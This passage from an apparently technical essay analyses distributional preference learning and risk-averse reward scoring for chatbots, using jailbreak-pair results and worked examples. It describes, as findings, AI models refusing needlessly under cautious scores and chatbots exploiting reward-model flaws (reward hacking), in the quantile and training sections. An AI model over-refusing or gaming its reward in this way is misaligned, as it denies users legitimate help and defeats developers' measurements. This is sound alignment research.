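A developer would want DPL to identify the reply whose score depends on the objective, as well as the pair on which labels split. One comparison can't do this. Suppose J has a mean of 1.0 and a deviation of 1.0, and R has a mean of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.3. The predicted chance that J wins is

Φ(0.5 / √(1.0² + 0.3²)) = 0.684.

If the standard deviations are swapped, so that J has 0.3 and R has 1.0, the chance is still 0.684, because the formula uses only the sum of the two variances. The harmful answer is disputed in the first case, and the refusal is disputed in the second. No number of labels on this pair can distinguish the two cases, even though ranking J and R by a low quantile of their scores would order them differently in each.

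Other replies to the same prompt can help. With n replies, the mean-and-variance version has 2n numbers to determine, but adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and deviation by the same positive number, changes no prediction. That leaves 2n − 2 unknowns, while the labels give one probability for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Replies per prompt | Unknowns | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
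| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

So at least four replies per prompt are generally needed, with every pair compared often enough to estimate its split. Even then, having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution.

With three replies, a pair whose outcome is certain can supply some of the missing information. In the example with J, R and B at w = 0.6, J beats each refusal 60% of the time and R always beats B. A mean-and-variance model can come close to these rates if J has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and R and B have means of 0 and −0.05 and standard deviations of 0.01 each.

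| Pair | True chance | Bradley-Terry fit | Mean-and-variance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| J preferred to R | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| J preferred to B | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| R preferred to B | 100% | 82% | 99.98% |

The model can fit these preferences only by giving J a wide range. R always beats B, so their ranges must be narrow compared with the gap between them. But J does equally well against both, so that gap must be small compared with J's range. The model has therefore correctly marked J, the harmful answer, as the disputed one. The means rank J first, while the Bradley-Terry scores rank R first.

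This depends on which replies are in the pool. If we replace B with J′, a sloppier full answer that is worse than J under both objectives, J always beats J′, and each of them beats R 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, the model must now give the two harmful answers narrow ranges and R a wide one. With means of 0.30 for J, 0.25 for J′ and 0 for R, it fits the labels as closely as before, but it now marks the refusal as disputed, even though the labeler and its share w haven't changed.

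In both pools, the type of reply that appears only once gets the wide range. If a developer samples replies from a chatbot that usually refuses jailbreak prompts, the harmful answer is therefore more likely to get a wide range. If the chatbot usually complies, the refusals may get the wide ranges instead.

In the data Siththaranjan and colleagues used, each conversation has only two candidate replies, so any information about which reply is disputed must come from other conversations. Because a network shares its weights across prompts, it can learn that full answers to harmful requests have wide ranges, provided such answers also appear in comparisons that determine those ranges. The researchers' example suggests that this can happen. On the stop-sign prompt, their mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean and a higher variance than the refusal. The label on that pair can't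 account for the difference in variance, so the network must have generalised. But this is a single example, and the researchers leave open the conditions under which DPL estimates the distributions accurately.

DPL doesn't recover severity either, because the labels don't contain that information. The proof that comparisons cannot always reveal expected utility also applies to DPL's mean scores.

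### Both replies face the same objective

When a labeler compares two replies, it judges both by the same objective. Distributional preference learning draws their scores independently, as if the labeler could judge one by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. It therefore misrepresents pairs of replies whose scores rise and fall together as the objective changes.

Suppose J scores 1.1 when the labeler judges by helpfulness and −0.9 when it judges by harmlessness, while J′ scores 1.0 and −1.0. The labeler uses each objective half the time. J scores higher under both, so it wins every comparison. If the scores were instead drawn independently from the same two distributions, J would win only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the draws would pair J's low score with the high score for J′.

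If DPL had learned the true distributions, its predicted win rate for J against J′ would be too low. Training could raise it by narrowing the ranges or moving the means apart. Labels on this pair therefore push the widths of both harmful answers' ranges towards zero, although both answers are about as disputed as a reply can be. Only comparisons with replies of a different type push the ranges wider.

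These pressures can't always be reconciled. In the pool of J, J′, R and B at w = 0.6, J always beats J′, R always beats B, and each harmful answer beats each refusal 60% of the time. If independent scores always put J above J′, some threshold t must exist that J never falls below and J′ never exceeds. Similarly, R never falls below some threshold s, and B never exceeds it. If t is above s, J always beats B. If t is below s, J′ never beats R. Neither result matches the labels, and allowing ties at the thresholds doesn't help.

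So no set of independent score distributions can reproduce these labels exactly, whether the distributions are normal, spread over ten score levels, or of any other form. A DPL model trained on these labels must get at least one pair wrong, and where the widest score ranges appear depends on which errors add least to the training loss. A model that drew one objective per comparison and scored both replies under it could fit all six pairs.

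The argument uses replies whose order within a type never changes under one objective, and mistakes in real labels make that order less clear. Still, jailbreak prompts probably often produce several compliant answers and several refusals, so the problem is unlikely to be rare in replies sampled from a chatbot.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preferences alone don't determine the position or scale of the scores in the mean-and-variance version, which they call a Gaussian reward model. Adding a constant to all the means leaves every preference probability unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by a positive constant. The Bradley-Terry model has only the first ambiguity, because its noise has a fixed size. A standard deviation of 2 in one trained model may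 therefore represent no more disagreement than a standard deviation of 0.5 in another.

This ambiguity does not change the order of responses at any quantile. The score at quantile q is μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · σ, and the shift and scaling turn it into c times the old score plus b, where c is positive. The ambiguity also leaves r² unchanged, because scaling multiplies both of its variances by c² and shifting changes neither.

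However, reward models only compare replies to the same prompt, so a different b and c for each prompt would also fit the labels. This would keep the rankings within each prompt but change r², which pools replies to different prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two replies, with mean scores of 0 and 1, and every reply's score has a variance of 1. The variance of the four means is 0.25, and r² is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Adding 4 to both scores on the second prompt raises the variance of the means to 4.25 and r² to 0.81, without changing any predicted preference.

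A trained network won't usually shift each prompt's scores so freely, since its weights are shared across prompts and training penalises large weights. But the labels don't prevent it, and the amount of shifting could differ between datasets. Some of the drop in r² on mixed labels could therefore come from how scores vary across prompts. Both versions of DPL show the drop, which is mildly reassuring because the categorical version keeps all its scores between 0 and 1.

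Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two extra labels per response, which they call anchors. Each records whether the response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, so that together they sort responses into something like bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that a response exceeds the lower threshold τ₁ and the higher threshold τ₂, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

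σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the first 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, its mean is 0.71 and its standard deviation is 0.55. Because the calculation uses one response at a time, it also shows which of two replies is disputed. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, scores can't be shifted separately for each prompt.

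Fang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true means and deviations. The model with anchors recovered both, but the models trained only on preferences did not. The model with anchors clearly outperformed the plain Gaussian model even when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

They also trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or models had judged each pair. Existing datasets rarely include ratings of individual responses, so they generated the anchors with either a separate Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model acting as judge. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the generated scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, for Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

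| Reward model | MultiPref data, 3B | HelpSteer3 data, 3B | HelpSteer2 data, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% | 87.6% |

Without anchors, learning a variance made little difference in these three settings. Anchors helped a lot in the first, somewhat in the second, and not at all in the third.

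Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to identifying the variance, but anchors also give the model new information about which responses are good. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on the same benchmark, so its anchors may transfer some of that accuracy to the model being trained. This transfer can't explain all the gains, because the 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 83.8%, higher than the judge's own 81.7%. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchors would help separate the two effects, but it isn't among the four approaches they compare.

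They do report more direct evidence about the variance. Without anchors, a response's estimated mean and deviation were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model hadn't learned them separately. Anchors weakened this correlation.

For one labeler who mixes objectives, the meaning of a response's deviation depends on where the anchors come from. If the labeler itself rated J several times, switching objectives each time, J would exceed a threshold on some occasions and not on others, and its deviation would reflect the split between objectives. The DeepSeek judges instead gave each response one overall score and ran at temperature 0, which makes their output close to deterministic. Variation in those anchors therefore reflects how hard the judge's ratings are to predict from the response, not how divided the labeler is.

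The judge also has its own balance between objectives. Its overall score gave safety a weight of 0.10, against 0.25 each for following instructions and factual accuracy. A developer who used these anchors to measure the labeler's balance would mix in the judge's, which gives little weight to safety.

### Lasting disagreement or noise?

Even an accurate range wouldn't show why a labeler's verdicts vary. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what we can learn from a split in the labels on one comparison. They assume that each annotator has a stable type, such as a lasting concern for safety. On a given comparison, an annotator may prefer either response or have no preference, in which case they flip a fair coin if they have to choose.

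They define three quantities for each comparison. The average preference μ runs from −1 to 1, and the first response wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the labels. The lasting disagreement τ is the variance between types in how strongly they lean one way. The undecided share α is how often an annotator has no preference. (These μ and τ are separate from the mean score and the anchor thresholds.)

Anonymous two-choice labels determine only μ. For a given μ, every combination of α and τ that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² produces the same distribution of labels. When J beats R in 60% of labels, μ is 0.2. With no undecided annotators, τ could then be anywhere from 0, where everyone leans slightly towards J and often wavers, to 0.96, where 60% of annotators always choose J and 40% always choose R. At another extreme, 80% of responses could be coin flips and the other 20% real preferences for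 J.

No statistical test on such labels can reliably tell these cases apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that if two cases produce the same labels, any test will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

They propose finding τ by asking the same annotator twice. Two labels from different annotators disagree more often than two from the same annotator, by exactly τ/2. The table applies this to three populations that would each prefer J to R in 60% of labels.

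| Annotators | Two different annotators disagree | Same annotator disagrees with itself | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always judge by helpfulness, 40% always by harmlessness | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Each switches between objectives, with w = 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Each leans slightly towards J and often slips | 48% | 48% | 0 |

The second and third rows are identical. When one labeler switches, its type stays the same and only its objective changes. Repeats average over the objective just as they do over random slips, so all of the switching counts as noise. Saravanan and colleagues' decision rule would then be to denoise the labels, which has the same drawback for a switching labeler as majority voting.

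The theorem defines lasting disagreement as disagreement between types, so this isn't an error in the theorem. It could be applied to one labeler by treating the objective as the type, but only if the labeler kept the same objective both times they answered a repeated question. The researchers' own tests use synthetic data built to match their assumptions.

The theorem also applies to each comparison separately, while DPL combines many. The win rates across J, R and B can rule out ordinary Bradley-Terry errors, but they can't distinguish a labeler that switches objectives from one whose estimate of J's danger keeps changing. DPL would give J a wide range of scores in both cases.

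### Scores with several peaks

A switching labeler gives J a high value under one objective and a low value under the other. A bell curve fitted to both values has one broad peak, centered on a middling score that the labeler never gives. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it reaches a score, as image generators do with pictures. Running the network 32 times on the same response gives 32 scores, whose distribution can have any shape.

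The researchers checked the shape against a dataset in which several people rated the same responses from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of responses received ratings that differed by at least two points, and 24% received both low and high ratings. The researchers counted a response's sampled scores as multimodal (having several peaks) if the scores fell into separate parts of the scale.

| Human ratings of helpfulness | Responses with multimodal scores |
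|---|---|
| Differ by at most one point | 37.6% |
| Differ by two points or more | 55.5% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

Correctness ratings gave nearly the same pattern, rising from 37.6% to 62.0%. So the sampled scores carry information about disagreement between people. But they are weak evidence about any one response, because more than a third of the responses on which people roughly agreed also had multimodal scores. If the figures cover the same set of responses, finding multimodal scores raises the chance of a disagreement of two points or more from 43% to only about 53%.

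For helpfulness, the learned distributions were also closer to the human ratings than three simple alternatives were, on all three measures of distance. For correctness, the alternative that used the overall distribution of ratings for every response came slightly closer than the learned distributions on two of the three measures.

This evidence comes from a model trained on ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, not on preference labels. Ratings give each response its own score, so they avoid the ambiguities of comparisons. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on preference labels, but they tested only the ratings version against repeated human ratings. To train on preferences, they invented a score for each response, with the preferred response a fixed margin of 1 above the rejected one and the two centered on zero. They combined this with a Bradley-Terry loss.

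The invented scores seem likely to create peaks that don't come from disagreement. A reply's invented score is 0.5 each time it wins and −0.5 each time it loses. Suppose a perfectly consistent labeler always ranks R first, J second and B last. J beats B and loses to R, so half of its training scores are 0.5 and half are −0.5. A flexible model that fits these scores would give J two equal peaks, even though nobody disagrees about it. The average of a reply's invented scores would be its win rate minus 1/2, so ranking replies by this average would give the Borda ranking again. This argument is based on the training targets, not a measurement, and the Bradley-Terry loss may change the result in practice.

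In MultiPref, annotators gave fully consistent judgments on harmlessness in 87% of examples, but opposing judgments on helpfulness in 43%. If a weak labeler's own judgments follow the same pattern on ordinary prompts, many of the multimodal scores on those prompts would come from uncertainty about helpfulness alone, and would be little evidence of how the labeler weighs helpfulness against harm.

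## Can risk-averse scoring correct the balance?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed ranking replies by a low quantile of the score distributions that DPL learns, instead of by the mean. This penalizes a reply more when its score depends heavily on the objective. They used the 0.01 quantile, the score that a reply falls below only 1% of the time. In the mean-and-variance version, the score at quantile q is μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · σ. Because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, a reply's score at that quantile is its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

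The table applies this to J, the full harmful answer, and R, the refusal with a useful alternative. The second case swaps the two deviations.

| Case | Reply | Mean | Standard deviation | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.33 |
| 1 | R | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| 2 | J | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | R | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.83 |

In the first case, J has the higher mean but R has the higher 0.01 quantile, so R wins. R would also win at any other quantile below about the 24th percentile. In the second case, J wins at every quantile up to the 76th percentile, and its lead grows as the quantile gets lower. Both cases predict the same labels on this pair, so risk-averse scoring helps only if training gives the wider range to J.

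Risk-averse scoring corrected the balance on the stop-sign prompt. An ordinary reward model scored the article above the refusal, but under DPL the article's larger deviation put its 0.01 quantile below the refusal's.

### Results on the jailbreak pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored their 187 pairs of safe and jailbroken replies with models trained on the mixed labels.

| Reward model | Ranks replies by | Jailbreak rate | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
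|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | single score | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | mean | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | mean | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |

The mean-and-variance model, scored by the quantile, preferred the jailbroken reply on nine fewer prompts than the ordinary model did. That difference could easily be due to chance. Both models scored the same pairs, so the right test depends on how many pairs they ranked differently, which can't be worked out from the published rates. The gain would be significant at the 5% level in an exact test only if they differed on 17 pairs or fewer, for example if the mean-and-variance model corrected 13 of the ordinary model's errors and made four new ones.

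The categorical version's gain of 22 prompts is better supported. Even in the least favorable case, where the two models never made an error on the same pair, a gain that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. This calculation accounts for variation from the choice of prompts but not between training runs.

Without the quantile, both DPL models did worse than the ordinary model, by 10 and 13 prompts. Either deficit alone is within sampling error, but both are in the direction the three-reply example predicts. In that example, at a helpfulness share w of 0.6, the DPL means rank J first, while the ordinary scores rank R first. If the same happens in real training, DPL makes the average score more favorable to harmful answers, and the quantile has to undo this before it can improve on the ordinary model. For the mean-and-variance version, 10 of the 19 prompts the quantile corrected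 only made up the deficit.

Scoring by the quantile lowered the mean-and-variance version's helpfulness accuracy by two points. It didn't lower the categorical version's accuracy, which was already two points below the ordinary model's. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that risk aversion doesn't hurt performance on non-harmful prompts. But few pairs in the accuracy test probably compare a good answer with a needless refusal, so a model could become much more inclined to refuse without losing much accuracy.

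Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried a low quantile on two other kinds of reward model, each a set of reward functions. They ranked replies by the 10th percentile of the scores across the set. With their own method, which keeps a varied set of functions, the jailbreak rate fell from 17.6% to 15.0%, a difference of five prompts, and helpfulness accuracy barely changed. With functions sampled by how well they fit the data under the Bradley-Terry model, the jailbreak rate fell from 28.3% to 27.8%, a difference of one prompt, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, about the level of guessing.

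A plausible explanation for this failure is that the sampled functions differ because limited data leaves several good fits. Their spread then measures what the model hasn't learned, not conflict within the labeler's preferences, so scoring by a low percentile penalises unfamiliar replies. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead blame the Bradley-Terry assumption, which they think handles conflicting preferences badly. Their DPL figures add no independent support because they exactly match those originally reported.

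### The quantile sets the balance

Siththaranjan and colleagues say that risk aversion penalises responses on which helpfulness and harmlessness diverge. It therefore penalises disputed responses whether or not they are harmful, and the quantile determines how much dispute is tolerated.

The three-reply pool of J, R and the blunt refusal B shows how. DPL gives J a wide range there and R a very narrow one, so we can treat R's score as a fixed number r. The share of J's distribution above r is then J's chance of beating R, which the labels put at w. J's score at quantile q is above r only if more than 1 − q of its distribution is above r. So J outranks R only when

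w > 1 − q.

At the 0.01 quantile, the labeler would have to judge by helpfulness more than 99% of the time before J came out ahead. Labelers with w = 0.6 and w = 0.95 therefore lead to the same ranking, although they balance the objectives very differently. The ordinary reward model's ranking at least changes when w passes 2/3. A developer could reproduce that threshold by using the 0.33 quantile, but the threshold is specific to this pool of replies and isn't the labeler's intended balance either.

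The rule reverses if the pool contains J′, a sloppier harmful answer, instead of B. DPL then gives the wide range to the refusal, and by the same reasoning R outranks J only when w is below q. With the 0.01 quantile and the same labeler, replacing B with J′ changes J from almost certain to lose to almost certain to win.

No single quantile matches the labeler's own valuations, even when J gets the wide range. Suppose again that J scores 8 for helpfulness, R scores 3 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and only J's harmlessness varies. The second column gives the threshold that w must exceed for the labeler's average valuation to favor J, and the last column gives the quantile that would produce the same threshold.

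| J's harmlessness | J has the higher average valuation when w exceeds | Matching quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the stop sign) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| −100 (a catastrophe) | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The 0.01 quantile is stricter than the labeler's valuations require in all three rows, by a little for the catastrophe and by far too much for the stop sign. A quantile of 0.36 would be right for the middle row, but too strict for the stop sign and much too lax for the catastrophe. A low quantile applies the developer's caution equally to every disputed answer, however severe the harm.

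A model that knew the true valuations would behave differently. It would give J possible scores of 8 and 4, and R possible scores of 3 and 9. The 0.01 quantile would be the lower score, 4 for J and 3 for R, so J would win on the stop sign. If J's harmlessness were 0 or −100, R would win. This worst-case ranking would count the uselessness of a refusal as a risk, along with the harm of an answer. But DPL has no reliable way to learn the true valuations from preference labels.

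### Needless refusals

Not every harmlessness judgment goes against the full answer. Let d be the share of its harmlessness judgments in which the labeler objects to the full answer and prefers the refusals. The rest of the time it sees no problem and prefers the answer. The refusal then wins a share (1 − w) · d of all labels, and if the answer has the wide range, risk-averse scoring puts the refusal first when

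(1 − w) · d > q.

This table shows how often the labeler has to object before the refusal wins.

| Quantile | Objections needed at w = 0.6 | Objections needed at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 2.5% | more than 10% |
| 0.05 | more than 12.5% | more than 50% |
| 0.10 | more than 25% | the refusal never wins |
| 0.20 | more than 50% | the refusal never wins |
| 0.40 | the refusal never wins | the refusal never wins |

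Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A good answer prevents accidents, but a weak labeler might object to the mention of toxic gas in 5% of its harmlessness judgments. At w = 0.6, 98% of the labels then favor the answer over a refusal. An ordinary reward model would rank the answer first, and so would DPL at the 0.05 quantile. At the 0.01 quantile, DPL would rank the refusal first, because the 2% of labels favoring it exceed the 1% cutoff.

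Inconsistent preferences about something other than harm can have the same effect. If the labeler sometimes prefers detailed explanations and sometimes short ones, a detailed explanation may get a wide range of scores, and using a low quantile then lowers its score however safe it is. Refusals are similar across prompts, so their scores may vary less. A low quantile could then favor a refusal even on a topic where the labeler never considered harm.

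Reinforcement learning would turn such a preference into behavior. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hand-written reward that gives a model 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, whatever the image shows. This gives the model a systematic incentive to refuse too often. A second version removes that incentive by giving −0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering. The first version resembles a quantile score that ranks refusals higher on borderline requests, but its designers made it lopsided deliberately, while a developer using DPL might not notice that the score favors refusals.

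### Harms the labeler misses

If the labeler never objects, d is 0. J wins every label against R, whichever objective the labeler is using, so nothing in the labels causes DPL to widen J's range. J has a high mean and a high 0.01 quantile, so risk-averse scoring favors it as strongly as ordinary scoring does. This will probably happen when a jailbreak prompt is disguised well enough to fool a weak labeler every time.

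A strong student that groups the disguised request with openly harmful ones may still give the answer a wide range, but the range would be narrow if the student has also learned the labeler's leniency towards encyclopedia requests.

Risk-averse scoring can be unreliable when the labeler's judgments about harm are random. In the earlier example of a labeler with w = 0.6 that guesses whenever it judges by harmlessness, J beats R, J beats B and R beats B, each in 80% of labels. A mean-and-variance model can fit all three rates by giving J a wide range and the two refusals narrow ones, or equally well by giving B a wide range and J and R narrow ones. The 0.01 quantile ranks R above J under the first fit and J above R under the second, so which one ranks higher depends on other prompts or on chance details of training.

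The method also fails on a weak reward model's soft labels, for a simpler reason. Equal deviations for J, R and B fit those labels well, so taking the quantile subtracts the same amount from each score and doesn't change their order.

### The case for using it anyway

DPL's main advantage over combining separate helpfulness and harmlessness models is that it needs no record of the objective behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that such a record may be impossible to keep, because annotators who interpret the same instructions differently may be using different objectives without anyone knowing.

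The sensitivity that causes needless refusals also helps when the labeler rarely recognizes a danger. With w = 0.6 and the 0.01 quantile, the reward model prefers the refusal even if the labeler recognizes the danger in only one of 20 harmlessness judgments. An ordinary reward model would ignore such a small minority of labels, and majority voting would delete it. For requests that could lead to mass casualties, many developers would accept some needless refusals in return for this sensitivity.

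The developer can also change the quantile after training, because the model has already learned the distributions. Tuning it can separate harmful answers from legitimate ones if the labeler objects to the harmful ones more often. Suppose w is 0.6, and the labeler objects to harmful answers in 30% of its harmlessness judgments and to alarming but legitimate answers in 5%. Scoring at any quantile between 0.02 and 0.12 then ranks both kinds correctly, while scoring at 0.01 leads the model to refuse both. If the labeler objects to both kinds equally often, no quantile separates them.

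To find that interval, the developer needs harmful and legitimate prompts for which someone has already decided the right response. This is far less work than recording an objective for every label, but whoever chooses those prompts then sets the balance. Tuning on jailbreak pairs alone would always favor more caution, because nothing in them penalizes a needless refusal.

### Training chatbots on cautious scores

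Since the jailbreak test, several studies have trained or steered chatbots with some form of caution. None trained a chatbot on a low-quantile score learned from blended labels and then counted both jailbreaks and needless refusals.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) comes closest. Its reward model learns from ratings rather than comparisons. The model estimates 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, and a second network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt. Dorka scores each response by the average of −e^(−λr) over its distribution of rewards r, rather than by a single quantile. A larger λ penalises low rewards more heavily. For normal distributions, this ranks responses by μ − λσ²/2. In the first case of the worked example, R would overtake J once λ exceeded about 1.1.

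Dorka trained two chatbots from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one with this cautious score and one with the average reward. The cautious chatbot had higher estimates for the 5th to 25th percentiles of reward, and the two had similar average rewards. This is encouraging, but Dorka used the same reward model to train and grade the chatbots. The comparison therefore shows that training raised the targeted scores, but it doesn't show whether people would find the responses safer.

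Dorka's method penalises disagreement within an attribute, but it may miss conflict between attributes because it combines them by averaging their quantiles. The 5th percentile of the final distribution, for example, is the weighted average of the attributes' 5th percentiles. Suppose every rating of an answer is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every quantile of the combined distribution is then 0.5, so the distribution has no spread and the cautious score treats the answer like one rated 0.5 on both. A distribution with half its probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1 would show the conflict, and with λ = 5 it would score the same as a certain reward of only about 0.23.

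Fang and colleagues used low quantiles from their mean-and-variance model with anchors to choose among several chatbot replies to each of 500 prompts. Lower quantiles led to better replies, as scored by a separate, larger reward model. That model scores general quality, so the result supports avoiding uncertain replies but doesn't show whether doing so reduces harm. In the same paper, a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on the mean-and-variance model without anchors quickly got worse because it learned to exploit flaws in the scores.

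A low quantile could make that exploitation worse. At the 0.01 quantile, lowering a reply's deviation by one point is worth as much as raising its mean by 2.33 points. A chatbot would gain most by finding replies whose deviations the model underestimates, and preference labels alone give poor estimates of the deviations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers some evidence that a separate pessimism score can catch this kind of exploitation. In a test on mathematics problems, not safety, the score flagged replies that an ordinary reward model rated highly for their length and technical vocabulary even though they ignored the required answer format.

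Other methods aim to improve a chatbot's worst responses rather than account for disagreement over a single response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual measure, conditional value at risk, which is the average reward of the worst fraction of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained chatbots to improve this average and reports better results than standard RLHF. But each response still has one reward. If a reward model trained on blended labels scores J above R, J won't count among the worst responses, and training won't discourage it.

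Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* by learning a separate cost model from harmlessness labels. They build on Safe RLHF, which limits a chatbot's average cost, but require the whole distribution of costs to improve on the original chatbot's. A weighting determines which quantiles matter most. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three random seeds each. The cost model judged which responses were safe, and GPT-4o-mini compared replies to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

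| Weighting of the cost quantiles | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 92% ± 5 | 38% / 22% / 40% | similar |
| A single quantile | 88% ± 10 | 40% / 29% / 32% | lower |
| Average of the costliest tail | 97% ± 0 | 29% / 47% / 25% | lower |
| Rising exponentially towards high costs | 96% ± 1 | 28% / 52% / 20% | similar |
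| Safe RLHF itself | 93% ± 0 | not applicable | not applicable |

The version that used a single quantile had the lowest share of safe responses, the most variation between seeds, and a higher average cost than Safe RLHF. Given the variation between seeds, only the exponential weighting looks clearly better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench. These quantiles describe costs across many responses, so the result doesn't apply directly to DPL, but it suggests that a score based on several low quantiles may be a steadier training target than the 0.01 quantile alone.

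Chittepu and colleagues found that the two most cautious-looking rows, the single quantile and the highest-cost tail, also won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF. They describe this as a trade-off that medical or legal applications might accept. They measured helpfulness by a reward model's score on prompts from a safety dataset, which doesn't show whether a chatbot gives slightly worse answers or refuses questions it should answer.

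## What helps if the labels can be collected or combined differently?

The simplest change is to ask the weak labeler which reply in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmless, and to store the two answers separately. A careful labeler would compare J (the full harmful answer), R (the refusal with a useful alternative) and B (the blunt refusal) as follows.

| Pair | More helpful | More harmless |
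|---|---|---|
| J and R | J | R |
| J and B | J | B |
| R and B | R | R |

A developer can count conflict pairs directly by finding where the columns disagree, as they do on the first two pairs. The developer can also measure the labeler's balance. If the same labeler has given ordinary blended labels on 1,000 conflict pairs, and 600 of those labels match the helpfulness answer, w is about 0.6, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

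The developer can then train one reward model on each column and combine their scores with a chosen weight v for helpfulness. The developer now knows v and can change it without collecting new labels, but the ranking doesn't automatically improve. If the labeler never slips and the developer averages the two Borda counts using v, J outscores R when v exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as with blended labels.

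Separate answers also give the developer a full ranking of the replies on each objective, so it can penalize the reply that comes last, which win rates alone don't allow. If it subtracts a point from the last-place reply on each question, J loses a point on harmlessness and B loses one on helpfulness, so R comes first at any v between 0 and 1. This rule also depends on the pool. If a harmful reply worse than J is added, J no longer comes last and ties with R.

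Asking separate questions still doesn't reveal how bad a harm is, because the labeler only picks a winner. The two situations in the earlier proof that comparisons can't reveal expected utility would also produce identical answers to the separate questions. Scores for single replies can carry more information. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a language model judge that answers one question at a time about a reply: whether it contains harmful content, whether it refuses, and how helpful it is on a five-level scale. For harm, the score is the probability that the judge answers "true". That probability measures how sure the judge is, so a judge certain that a stop-sign article does slight harm could give it the same score as a nerve agent recipe.

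Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately takes at least twice as many labels, and both sets will contain errors. Suppose the two objectives conflict in 10% of pairs and the labeler answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The two answers would then disagree on 24% of pairs, and two thirds of those disagreements would be false alarms. Asking each question three times and keeping the majority answer would cut disagreements to 14% of pairs, a third of them false alarms. Majority voting is safer here than with blended labels because a minority answer about a single objective is usually a mistake.

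Someone also has to choose v. Blended labels contain a choice as well, but the labeler makes it.

### Naming the criterion first

Asking separate questions only works if the labeler answers the question it was asked. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) tests how well language models do this. The paper's approach first selects a context, such as a sentence stating the criterion, then judges the responses under that context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues argue that distributional preference learning leaves the context implicit, and so doesn't settle which response is better when that depends on the context.

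GPT-4 Turbo wrote over 20,000 test examples in which the context decides which response is preferred. For example, a prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. Each wins under a different criterion, so without the criterion no model can do better than chance. Some examples state the criterion directly, and others describe a scenario from which the model must infer it. In a check on 100 samples, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

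| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| The Mistral model after training on such examples | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Small models can therefore follow a stated criterion fairly well, and training improves them a lot. But the examples were easy, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the responses to fit the criteria.

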